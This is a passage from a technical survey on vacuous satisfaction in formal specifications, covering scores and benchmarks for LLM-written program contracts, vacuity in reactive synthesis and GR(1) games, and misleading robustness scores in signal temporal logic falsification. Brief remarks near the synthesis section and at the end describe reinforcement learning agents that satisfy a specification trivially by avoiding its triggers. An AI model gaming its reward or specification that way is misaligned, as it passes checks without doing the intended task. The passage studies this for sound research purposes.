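| postcondition correctness | a real input with its real output is allowed | the postcondition is wrong |
| postcondition completeness | a real input with an altered output is forbidden | the postcondition is too weak |
| precondition correctness | an input that the function handles is allowed | the precondition is too strong |
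| precondition completeness | an input on which the function fails is forbidden | the precondition is too weak |

`changeCase` returns `B` for the input `b`. The model's contract also allows a stub to return `C`, which lowers the contract's postcondition completeness. The input `+` lowers its precondition correctness. The contract's author can therefore see which clause to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

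Each function gets five input–output pairs, with up to five altered outputs per pair. For every check, the tool tries to prove that the contract allows the pair and, separately, that the contract forbids it. If neither proof succeeds, the check doesn't count, so a timeout can't raise the score as it can with code mutants.

Of the verified contracts, 65.2% reached at least 0.75 for postcondition correctness, 40.1% for completeness, and 35.6% for both. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, verified 94% of one set of methods, but only 2% of the set passed both thresholds, mainly because its preconditions contradicted each other. Daikon, which infers contracts from observed runs, produced postconditions for the absolute-value function that roughly amounted to "if the input is one of these three numbers, the output is one of these three", which is true but almost useless.

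The scores are better for diagnosis than for ranking. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 of the contracts, and a threshold of 0.75 on both postcondition scores matched their judgment in 67 cases. On the 55 contracts where a mutation score was defined, that score correlated more strongly with their completeness ratings than the new score did (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.45). However, only 27% of the mutant rejections counted by the mutation score came from a postcondition that ruled the mutant out. Timeouts made up 32%, and most of the rest were other failures in the mutated code.

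Misu and colleagues also gave the four scores to coding agents as feedback, then graded the final contracts on tests the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. Claude Code gained 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively, but the share of its contracts that verified fell from 68% to 45% on the harder benchmark. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task.

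### Telling defective implementations apart

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests postconditions by running them on 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's own tests. It counts as complete if it is correct and every defective version of the method violates it. Each method has about 24 defective versions, some made by standard mutation operators and others by a language model asked to introduce a bug. Zhang and Zhai kept only versions that fail the project's tests, which removes equivalent mutants.

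These are the shares for a single attempt, averaged over both languages and over prompts with the code, its description or both:

| Model | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the relation between correctness and completeness is more likely to last. Claude's postconditions were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often, so a ranking by correctness alone would favor models that write cautious postconditions. More than half of the incorrect postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined misused the contract language. A short guide to its syntax raised Claude's correct share to 81.4% but its complete share only to 28.3%, which widened the gap between them.

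In 50 cases where a correct set of postconditions missed a defect, 78% of the omissions concerned the return value. The postconditions checked its type, a rough range or a special case, but not the main computation. Another 16% left part of an object's state unconstrained. Over a third of the 50 cases involved a plain value such as a number, so complicated data structures do not explain the weakness.

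Missing even one defect out of 24 counts as incomplete, but this standard is attainable because every method has a reference set that catches all its defects. A model that could see the defects drafted these sets, and experts repaired them. The models under test never saw the defects.

### Too weak and too strong

Mutants reveal whether a contract lets wrong code through, but not whether it shuts correct code out. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, test for both. They gave models 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces and asked for contracts in Verus. Tests come in four groups: valid inputs and correct outputs, which the contract should accept, and invalid inputs and incorrect outputs, which it should reject. (Agarwal and colleagues call a contract complete if it accepts everything correct, nearly the opposite of the usage above.)

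They illustrate the groups with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, where the answer is −1 if the number is absent:

- A precondition that requires strictly increasing values is too strong, because it excludes arrays with repeated numbers.
- A precondition that checks only the array's length is too weak, because it admits unsorted arrays.
- A postcondition that requires a valid position is too strong, because it forbids the answer −1.
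- A postcondition that accepts any position holding the number is too weak, because the position may not be the leftmost.

Most of the cases that a contract should reject come from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors wrote to break each other's programs. An input that Codeforces ruled invalid tests the precondition. If the input was valid and the attacked program gave a wrong answer, that answer tests the postcondition.

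Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%, while those of three open-weight models did so on between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if only the tests that a contract should accept had counted, so on nearly a fifth of the problems its contract accepted everything it should have, but also something it should have rejected. There were 187 problems where it wrote a wrong contract and each input has one right answer. It solved 153 of these in Python, so difficulty with the problems themselves does not explain most of its failures. When it judged 191 of its own faulty contracts, it approved 49.

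Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, use tests while generating contracts. Each of their 110 Dafny programs comes with assertions such as "searching [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 returns 1". Dafny tries to prove these from the function's contract alone, so an assertion fails if the postcondition is too weak to imply the expected result.

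Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and proofs that Dafny accepted for 108 programs, within eight attempts each. Faria and colleagues examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the function verified and would have counted as a success if the tests had not exposed a weak or missing postcondition. Of the final contracts, 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's. The other four passed all the ordinary tests, but three had preconditions weaker than the description and one had too strong a postcondition.

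These results are far better than those on POSTCONDBENCH, but the tasks are easier. The programs average 23 lines, and the models saw the code, a description and the tests used to evaluate their output. The results also depend on which tests are used. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026), 24 models formalized 40 informal descriptions, and adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong contracts that had passed the handwritten ones.

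### Does the contract fix the output?

The two-copy check for complete property sets also works for contracts. A tool writes a function that calls the original function twice with the same input and asserts that the results agree. The verifier uses only the contract to analyze each call, so a proof means that the contract allows at most one output per input. *SpecAgent* (2026) runs this check while a model drafts a contract, and treats a failed proof as evidence that the contract is weak.

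A proof can fail because the contract is weak or because the solver needs a hint. To show that a contract is weak, *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires another implementation that satisfies it and an input on which the two implementations give different outputs. One contract, for the number of rungs to add to a ladder, requires only that the answer not be negative. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, but the right answer is 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1.

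Silva and colleagues reached a verdict on the contracts of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 of them weak. For one benchmark, a language model had been asked to write a strong and a weak contract for every problem. In that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong were found to be weak.

"Weak" here means only that more than one output is possible, which may be deliberate. Faria and colleagues' linear search should return any position of a number, or −1 if it is absent. The table compares how each check treats the intended contract and two faulty ones that Claude wrote for this function:

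| Check | Allows results below −1 | Any matching position (intended) | First matching position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutants of the code | exposes the fault if a mutant returns such a number | a search from the other end survives | rejects that search too, and so looks better |
| tests of required answers | fail | pass | pass |
| tests that ought to fail | do fail, so no warning | do fail, so no warning | one succeeds, which exposes the fault |
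| proof that the output is unique | impossible | impossible | succeeds |
| equivalence with a reference contract | fails | succeeds | fails |

A test that should fail asserts something the description does not guarantee, such as that searching [3, 2, 1, 3] for 3 returns position 0. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the contract is too strong. When Faria and colleagues added such tests for their four faulty contracts, Claude corrected all four.

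Only the comparison with a reference contract separates all three cases for every possible input, but someone has to write the reference. The implementation can't serve as one, because here it happens to return the first position and would make the over-strong contract look exact. Experts' contracts are expensive, and people also misjudge how strong contracts are. In the benchmark that human annotators had labelled, Silva and colleagues proved that 19 of the contracts labelled strong were weak.

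## Vacuity in controllers synthesized from specifications

When a contract is too weak, a wrong program can pass, but at least a programmer wrote it to do something useful. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds the controller from the specification alone. Any controller that satisfies the specification for every input sequence counts as correct, and the trivial ones are often the easiest to find.

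Suppose the specification is P1, with req as an input and grant as an output. An arbiter that always grants satisfies P1 regardless of the requests, and Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Vacuity in synthesis* that synthesis can legitimately return this one-state controller. A vacuous pass in model checking is usually an accident, such as a missing transition in a design meant to work, whereas a synthesis algorithm chooses the system itself and may choose any that satisfies P1.

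How a controller can satisfy an obligation vacuously depends on whether it controls the event that triggers the obligation. Requests are inputs, so the controller can't prevent them, but it can make them irrelevant by granting all the time. If a rule requires a valve to close eventually after it opens, a controller that operates the valve can never open it. A reinforcement learning agent may learn to avoid triggers in the same way. Maoz and Shalom found many GR(1) specifications to be inherently vacuous, but a controller can exploit a specification that isn't. P1 is not inherently vacuous, because it also has sensible controllers, such as the three-state arbiter.

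### Searching for a small controller

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues build on bounded synthesis, which looks for a controller with a fixed number of states:

1. As in model checking, build an automaton for the traces that violate the specification. It accepts a trace if it can visit one of its accepting states infinitely often.
2. Choose a number of controller states, and leave their outputs and transitions as unknowns for an SMT solver to fill in.
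3. Run the automaton in step with the unknown controller. The solver must give a number to every pair of automaton state and controller state that some run reaches.
4. Require that this number never falls from one step to the next, and that it rises at every step that leaves an accepting state.
5. If the solver finds no solution, allow more states and try again.

A violating trace would have to go round a loop through an accepting state, and the number assigned to that state would then have to be larger than itself. Any solution is therefore a correct controller. *BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2018) describes a tool that raises the size limit step by step and so always returns a smallest controller. Small circuits are cheaper to build, but a controller needs states to remember whether anyone has made a request, so the search favours controllers that ignore requests.

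### Requiring interesting witnesses

To rule out such controllers, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues require an interesting witness for every part of the formula. The controller M must satisfy φ on all runs and, for each atomic proposition ψ in φ, have some run that violates the strengthened formula φ[ψ ← ⊥]. For P1 this gives two extra requirements:

- Some run violates G F grant, so the grants eventually stop. The controller that always grants has no such run.
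- Some run violates G(not req), so it contains a request. Every controller has such a run, because the environment can always send a request, and this requirement therefore achieves nothing.

Linear temporal logic can't express "some run", so the solver needs a second set of constraints. The tool builds an automaton that accepts the desired runs, and the solver marks a single path through the pairs of states. The numbers assigned to these pairs must fall at every step of the path, except at steps that leave an accepting state. They can't fall forever, so the path must visit accepting states infinitely often, as an accepted run does. The extra constraints do not change the asymptotic complexity of the problem. *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗* (Khalimov and Bloem, 2017) extended bounded synthesis to all of CTL*.

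The main example is an arbiter for two clients. Each client's requests must eventually lead to a grant, and the two clients must never hold a grant at the same time. The smallest controller has two states and alternates grants between the clients forever, whether or not they make requests. With the extra requirements, the tool returns a controller in which either client's grants can stop. But if neither client ever makes a request, this controller keeps issuing grants to the second client. It satisfies the specification non-vacuously, although probably no designer would want it.

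### More and less vacuous controllers

Since passing the vacuity check is not enough, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues also compare controllers. Controller M′ is less vacuous than M if, for every part of the formula, each input sequence that produces an interesting witness in M also produces one in M′, and for at least one part some input sequence does so only in M′. Their tool, PARTY, runs the current controller alongside an unknown one on the same inputs and uses the solver to find one that is less vacuous. It repeats this until no better controller of the permitted size exists or the user is satisfied. For the two clients, it ends with a four-state controller in which each client's grants stop once its requests stop, and no controller of any size is less vacuous than this one.

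Other specifications have no single best controller. Suppose a request at the start requires both grant1 and grant2 at the next step, and at least one of the two must be true at that step even without a request. When there is no request, the controller can withhold grant1 or grant2, but not both. Each choice gives a witness that the other lacks, so the two controllers are incomparable.

For some specifications, controllers can be made less and less vacuous without end. One example is the formula (G req) → (F grant), which requires a grant at some point if the request stays on forever. The only useful witness is a trace with no grant at all. A controller that grants only after the request has stayed on for more than k steps has a witness for every input sequence in which the request drops after at most k steps. If it waits one step longer, it keeps all these witnesses and gains those in which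 the request drops after exactly k + 1 steps. No controller may wait forever, so there is an infinite chain of ever less vacuous controllers, each larger than the one before.

Each is also slower, so in this example a less vacuous controller is one that grants less readily. For P1 the ordering ignores delay. An arbiter that takes a thousand steps to answer, and stops granting when the requests stop, ranks equal to one that answers at once. The ordering also ignores a finite number of needless grants. One of the two least vacuous controllers that Bloem, Chockler and colleagues give for P1 issues a grant at the first step, before any request could have arrived.

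### Do less vacuous controllers match the designer's intent?

Bloem, Chockler and colleagues conjecture that a non-vacuous controller is more likely to be what the designer wanted. They could not test this on real projects because, they say, nobody in industry writes specifications of real systems for synthesis. Instead, they took complete specifications of three arbiters, deleted some of the rules, and ran non-vacuous synthesis on the rest. In all three cases, the resulting controller satisfied the complete specification, after one, three and four rounds of improvement.

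However, the deleted rules all forbade grants that nobody needed, and the ordering favors controllers that withhold grants. If the researchers had deleted the rule that two clients never hold a grant together, the ordering would not have favored restoring it, because a controller that serves both clients at once and stops when they stop asking is already least vacuous without that rule. The conjecture is therefore plausible where a designer has written "if" and forgotten "only if". There is no evidence for other omissions, and Bloem, Chockler and colleagues stress that success is not guaranteed.

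They also measured running times on 164 benchmark specifications, with a limit of one hour each. Ordinary bounded synthesis found a controller for 85 of them. With the extra requirements, 27 of these were faster or took at most twice as long, but 21 took between 20 and 1,000 times as long, and three did not finish.

### Making the assumptions fail

Few controllers can meet their guarantees in every environment, so engineers usually specify "assumptions → guarantees". If a controller's own actions can make the assumptions fail, it can satisfy this specification through antecedent failure, without meeting the guarantees.

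*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the rows connect only through the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle, perhaps another robot, shares the maze and could block the middle column forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often, which forces it to leave the middle column repeatedly.

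Given this specification, the synthesis tool slugs produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot parks in the middle passage. In either case the obstacle can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption fails and the implication holds, even though the robot never does its job. According to *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026), the standard approach still permits this, for example when a robot stands beside a door so that it can never open.

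Ordinary vacuity detection would expose the robot in the maze, because the robot also satisfies "assumptions → false". Requiring an interesting witness would rule it out too, since some run would have to satisfy the assumptions. But requiring a single run is weak, because the robot could let the obstacle through on one particular sequence of moves and block it forever after any deviation.

One remedy is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) excludes any condition that the controller can make false. The assumption about the obstacle's two corners would then not qualify, because the robot can block them, and the engineer would have to describe the obstacle differently. The remaining remedies restrict the controller instead.

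### Keeping the assumptions possible

Chatterjee, Horn and Löding proposed obliging games in 2010. In these games, a controller and its environment take turns moving through a graph of states, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the controller's moves. Each game has a strong and a weak condition. The controller must satisfy the strong condition whatever the environment does. It must also ensure that, at any point in any run, the environment could still continue in a way that satisfies both conditions. A strategy that meets these two requirements is called gracious.

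In the maze, the strong condition is "assumptions → guarantees" and the weak condition is that the assumptions hold. A robot parked in the lower left corner fails the weak condition, because the obstacle can never reach that corner. A gracious robot keeps open at least one future in which the obstacle visits its corners, and in that future the robot must visit its own. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) describes the same requirement as a sequence of promises, in which the controller announces a complete future run that satisfies both conditions. The environment can follow that run forever or leave it at any of its own moves. If it leaves, the controller has to announce a new run.

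No formula about single traces can express this requirement, because it concerns which other runs remain available. Tools therefore need new algorithms or a translation into ordinary games. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) gives a translation that multiplies the number of states by roughly the size of an automaton for the weak condition. Earlier bounds on a gracious controller's memory grew exponentially with the size of the weak condition in general, but Hausmann and Piterman proved a bound that grows only linearly.

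Majumdar and colleagues apply the idea to GR(1), in which the controller and the environment each have goals to meet infinitely often. The usual algorithm accepts a state if the controller can reach its next goal from there or can keep the environment away from one of the environment's goals forever. The new algorithm accepts a state for the second reason only if some path onwards still exists, so a dead end like the robot's corner no longer counts as a success. The worst-case number of symbolic steps still grows with the square of the number of states.

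In practice it took about ten times as long on mazes of various sizes, and its controllers were much larger:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Environmentally-friendly algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

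The controllers from the usual algorithm blocked the obstacle in all of these mazes, so most of the difference in size arises because a robot that stands still needs little memory. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that nothing could block it, the controllers for the 3 × 20 maze had 3,926 and 6,000 states.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, since it ensures only that the obstacle has at least one way to reach its corners. Suppose the obstacle is heading to the upper right corner but has to return to the lower left to recharge. Meanwhile, the robot has moved into the middle column and is waiting there for the obstacle to finish its trip, so neither can proceed. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a "maximally flexible" environment.

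### Levels of cooperation

A controller can sometimes do more than keep the assumptions possible, but in other cases it can't do even that. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) argues that traditional synthesis only makes a controller correct, and that a good controller should also help the environment fulfil the assumptions where it can. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) therefore ranks controllers by what they can enforce and what they keep possible. It combines statements such as "the guarantees hold on every run" and "the assumptions remain possible at every point" into 15 distinct levels, one of them trivial.

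Their example is an IT provider who promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, a new one will eventually arrive, or the old one will work again and the customer will receive free printing supplies. The contract assumes that the road to the customer is clear infinitely often, and that a technician who works on the computer while the road is clear eventually fixes it. However, the provider can also block the road:

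| The provider's behaviour | The promise | The assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | the provider never keeps it once the computer breaks | fail |
| blocks the road and keeps sending printing supplies | may still come true if the computer recovers by itself | fail |
| leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | holds if the assumptions hold | always remain possible |
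| blocks the road and keeps delivering new computers | always holds | fail |
| leaves the road open and keeps delivering new computers | always holds | always remain possible |

All five satisfy "assumptions → guarantees". The last is at the highest level. The third and fourth are incomparable because one favours the assumptions and the other the guarantees, so an engineer has to say which matters more. The synthesis procedure builds a controller for the highest level it can enforce, and the controller moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour later makes that possible. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic.

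The last provider would rank differently under the vacuity ordering. New computers keep arriving whether or not the old one works, so the promise holds vacuously, as P1 does for an arbiter that always grants. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer rank this behaviour highly because the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone else. Their preference makes sense if acting without need does little harm, as may be the case for a grant signal, but a provider who has to pay for the computers would prefer the technician.

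## Vacuity in specifications over continuous signals

The controllers discussed so far handle facts that are either true or false. A car's software also handles continuously varying quantities such as speed, temperature and pressure, and its requirements often have deadlines in seconds. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the temporal operators. F[0,5] φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next 5 seconds, and G[0,30] φ means that it holds throughout the next 30. Metric interval temporal logic restricts this logic by forbidding time limits that consist of a single instant. Signal temporal logic extends these ideas to real-valued signals, so a formula can contain comparisons such as speed > 100.

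No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that combines continuous motion with discrete switching meets such a requirement. Engineers therefore often simulate the system and search for a violation, which they call falsification:

1. Choose an input, such as how far the driver presses the accelerator over 30 seconds.
2. Simulate the system and record the signals.
3. Compute the requirement's robustness, a number that is positive if the signals satisfy it and negative if they violate it.
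4. If the number is negative, report the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, let an optimizer choose another input that it expects to score lower.

The robustness ρ of speed > 100 is speed − 100. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two scores and "and" the smaller. F takes the largest score within its time limits, and G the smallest. Since p → q means "not p, or q", its robustness is:

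ρ(p → q) = max(−ρ(p), ρ(q))

### A high score for doing nothing

Consider the rule "whenever speed exceeds 100, the brake must be applied within 5 seconds". Let brake range from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed), and count anything above 0.5 as braking:

G(speed > 100 → F[0,5] brake > 0.5)

Suppose the car's top speed is 60. Then speed − 100 is always −40 or lower, so the antecedent alone gives the implication a score of at least 40 at every moment, whatever the brake does. G takes the smallest of these scores, which occurs at top speed, so the trace's score is 40.

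A car that exceeds 100 can score at most 0.5, because while it is above 100 the antecedent contributes a negative number and the brake's margin is at most 1 − 0.5. A slow car with no brakes therefore scores at least 80 times as high as a fast car that brakes perfectly.

For this rule, the score still guides the optimizer correctly, because the optimizer can only push it below 40 by making the car go faster. But an engineer who treats the 40 as a safety margin learns nothing about the brakes, and any algorithm that tries to raise the score can do so by keeping the car slow.

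### Checking the formula before the system

Some requirements hold for every signal because of how someone wrote them. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos check a formula in three steps before any simulation:

- Validity: can any signal satisfy the formula, and can any signal violate it?
- Redundancy: if the formula joins several requirements with "and", does one of them follow from the others?
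- Vacuity: does the formula keep its meaning when "false" replaces one of its comparisons? This is the test for inherent vacuity, with time limits added.

One requirement in an online survey was that at some time in the first 30 seconds the car goes over 100 and stays above it for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100), which every signal satisfies. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which is enough to satisfy F. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the implication is true at the start. Deleting "speed > 100 →" corrects the formula.

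Comparisons on the same signal depend on each other, so the formula must be rewritten before the vacuity step. In F[0,10](speed > 100 or F[0,10] speed > 80), the first comparison is redundant, since a speed above 100 is also above 80. A tool that treats the two comparisons as independent will miss this. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos divide the values into ranges that do not overlap, here "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100", and rewrite the formula in terms of these ranges. In the worst case, the number of ranges grows exponentially with the number of comparisons.

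They ran the three steps on 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which 20 people from a university and 10 from industry had used a graphical tool to translate descriptions of a car's behaviour into formulas. Five formulas failed the validity check, nine of the rest had a redundant part, and five more were vacuous, for a total of 19 (22%). One user of the graphical tool had written the same tautology as the survey respondent. The other 68 formulas may still be wrong, because the checks do not compare a formula with the description it should express.

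Each step checks whether any signal satisfies a timed formula, which can take exponential memory. The paper lists times for five faulty formulas. Four took between 7 seconds and about two minutes, and one took 11 hours. If a formula's only temporal operator is G ("always"), a tool can first try it without the time limits. "Always" is a stronger requirement than "always for 40 seconds", so any signal that satisfies the untimed formula also satisfies the timed one. In the measured cases, this shortcut was between 36 and 333 times as fast as the timed check.

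### Checking the simulated traces

A formula that passes all three steps can still hold vacuously on a particular trace, as the braking rule does on the trace that peaks at 60. To detect this, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos check whether the antecedent is false at every moment when it is evaluated. They find those moments by adding up the time limits of the surrounding operators. In G[1,2](F[3,5] b → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)), for example, c is evaluated only between seconds 5 and 8, so a trace in which c occurs only at second 3 is vacuous with respect to c.

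They also consider replacing each comparison in turn with "false", as in the vacuity check for formulas, and state as a theorem that any trace satisfying a formula with an "or" satisfies at least one of the resulting formulas. This theorem is incorrect. Suppose every request needs an acknowledgment within two seconds, and a trace contains one request, a prompt acknowledgment, and then nothing. The trace satisfies the requirement but violates both resulting formulas, "there is never a request" and "there is always an acknowledgment within two seconds". Such a trace is an interesting witness, and a useful check must distinguish it from a trace with no requests.

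They applied the antecedent check to four published requirements for a simulated automatic transmission:

| Requirement | Vacuous traces |
|---|---|
| no shift from gear 2 to gear 1 and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| no shift out of gear 1 within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| if the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm, the car does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | 97 of 307 |
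| within 10 seconds the car reaches 80, and from then on the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 |

They conclude that testers should look for inputs that trigger the antecedents. But three of the four formulas are wrong, so better inputs would not be enough for them. The first is G[0,27.5]((gear 2 and F(0,0.04] gear 1) → G[0,2.5] not gear 2). Its last part applies from the present moment, when the antecedent requires the car to be in gear 2. The implication fails whenever its antecedent is true, so a trace can satisfy the formula only vacuously. The second formula has the same fault. Unless these are misprints, the vacuity step for formulas would have exposed both. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) avoids the contradiction in a similar rule by starting the last interval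 just after the shift.

The fourth formula, F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine ≤ 4500), has an implication under "eventually", like the tautology. A car that starts from rest satisfies it at second 0, whatever happens later. The four traces that the check did not count as vacuous may well have passed for this reason too, because the check requires the antecedent to be false throughout the 10 seconds, although a single moment is enough to satisfy the formula. The formula is not a tautology, since a car that is already fast can violate it, so the validity step would not have caught the mistake.

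### Triggering the rule first

Vacuity-aware falsification first searches for inputs that make the antecedent true, then varies them to violate the whole formula. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, tested it on a Toyota model of an engine's fuel control. The specification required the error in the air–fuel ratio to stay below 0.8% from one to five seconds after any sharp opening or closing of the throttle. They ran each method 50 times, with up to 100 simulations per run.

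| Search method | Runs that found a violation |
|---|---|
| random inputs | 7 of 50 |
| random inputs, two stages | 9 of 50 |
| simulated annealing | 9 of 50 |
| simulated annealing, two stages | 29 of 50 |
| simulated annealing, only inputs that trigger the rule | 4 of 50 |

The increase from 9 to 29 is large, but the last row makes it hard to attribute to the antecedent, because the search did worse than the ordinary one when every input triggered the rule. That experiment allowed only a single throttle pulse, so the narrower choice of inputs may explain part of the drop. The researchers think this benchmark is difficult because the consequent is hard to violate. They also doubt that triggering the rule earlier leaves more time to find a violation, because each trigger puts the engine under observation for only five seconds.

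*ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2018) added results from FalStar, a tool that tries the most extreme throttle positions first. FalStar found a violation in all 50 runs, after six simulations on average, without a separate stage for the antecedent. The gear-shift rules, once corrected, would be a fairer test of the two-stage method because fewer than 1% of the traces triggered their antecedents.

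A related method uses past simulations to estimate which region of the input space probably makes the antecedent true, and concentrates the search there. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* that both methods rely on the form of the formula. The second, for example, handles only rules of the form G(p → q) in which p concerns inputs and q concerns outputs.

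### Changing how the score is computed

Eddeland and colleagues keep a single search and change the scores instead. They use valued Booleans, which pair a truth value with a non-negative number for how strongly it holds. In their "additive" version, joining two true statements with scores x and y by "and" gives a score of 1/(1/x + 1/y) rather than the smaller of the two, so a change in either score changes the result. They also multiply the score of an implication's antecedent by a constant k, which encourages the optimizer to make the antecedent true before it works on the consequent.

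With k = 10, a car that travels at 60 without braking scores 400 at that moment instead of 40. This may help the search, but it makes the score even more misleading as a safety margin.

The additive scores worked clearly better than the standard scores for a rule that limits engine speed in fourth gear while the throttle is between 45 and 50. The standard scores worked clearly better for the gear-shift rule and two fuel-control rules. For several rules, random testing did as well as one of the two scoring methods. The experiments changed the treatment of "and" and of implications together, so they do not show what multiplying by k contributed.

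The same work translates requirements drawn as diagrams in the simulation program Simulink into signal temporal logic. The translator handled 94 requirements for two models from Volvo, one of an electric car's motor and one of its battery. It also records the condition under which each part of a requirement applies, but the search does not yet use these conditions.

The translation shows how much the score depends on wording. Suppose the speed limit is 50 up to third gear and 200 in higher gears, and the car is doing 20 in second gear. We can write the requirement as two implications joined by "and", or as two cases joined by "or":

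- (gear ≤ 3 → speed < 50) and (gear > 3 → speed < 200) scores 30, the distance to the speed limit.
- (gear ≤ 3 and speed < 50) or (gear > 3 and speed < 200) scores 1, the distance to the next case.

The two formulas are equivalent, but an optimizer will see a different landscape for each.

### Separating inputs from outputs

Ferrère and colleagues attribute the misleading scores to the fact that the standard definition treats all signals alike. Their interface-aware version asks the engineer to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and then computes two numbers:

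- Output robustness treats everything except the outputs as fixed. A comparison that involves no output scores +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false.
- Input vacuity ignores what the outputs do. A comparison that involves an output scores 0.

Take the braking rule for a controller that receives the speed as an input and sets the brake as an output:

| Trace | Standard robustness | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
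|---|---|---|---|
| peaks at 60, never brakes | 40 | +∞ | 40 |
| peaks at 105, brakes fully within 5 seconds | at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| peaks at 105, never brakes | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The infinite score means that no change to the brake signal could violate the rule at these speeds. The 40 in the last column is how much the speed can change before the rule applies.

In an experiment with Toyota's engine model, the rule applied only if the accelerator pedal moved by more than 10 degrees, and the test input moved it by 9.95. The test therefore did not exercise the rule, but its standard score of 0.08 looked like a narrow, genuine pass. The infinite output robustness showed that the pass was vacuous, and the input vacuity of 0.05 was the number of degrees by which the input fell short of the threshold.

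The distinction also affects the search for violations. With the pedal angle in degrees, the standard score and output robustness led the optimizer to the same violation. Ferrère and colleagues then expressed the angle in revolutions, which changed the threshold from 10 to 0.028. While the pedal is still, the rule holds by exactly this margin. Because G takes the smallest score over the whole trace, any larger margin in the air–fuel ratio had no effect on the result. The standard score stayed at 0.028 for all 100 simulations, so the optimizer could not use it to choose better inputs. Output robustness does not measure the pedal, and a search that used it found a violation after 88 simulations.

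On an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell, a true-or-false input had the same effect, and the standard score was 0.5 for every pass and −0.5 for every failure. Output robustness gave more varied scores, but the search found no violation with either score. The method has since spread beyond the original prototype, and *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring library with a Python interface that supports interface-aware formulas.

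The meaning of these scores depends on where the engineer draws the system boundary. If the test covers the whole car, the driver's pedals are the inputs and the speed is an output. The trace that peaks at 60 then has an output robustness of 40, and the score again does not show that the rule never applied. The transmission requirements have the same problem, because their antecedents concern gears, engine speed and vehicle speed, which are all model outputs. Ferrère and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a complement to checking whether the antecedent ever occurs.

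## Vacuous satisfaction by reinforcement learning agents

In falsification, an optimizer varies a system's inputs to find a violation, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes the system itself. An agent takes actions in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, meaning one complete run. If the reward depends on a temporal formula, the agent is as free as a synthesized controller to satisfy the formula trivially.

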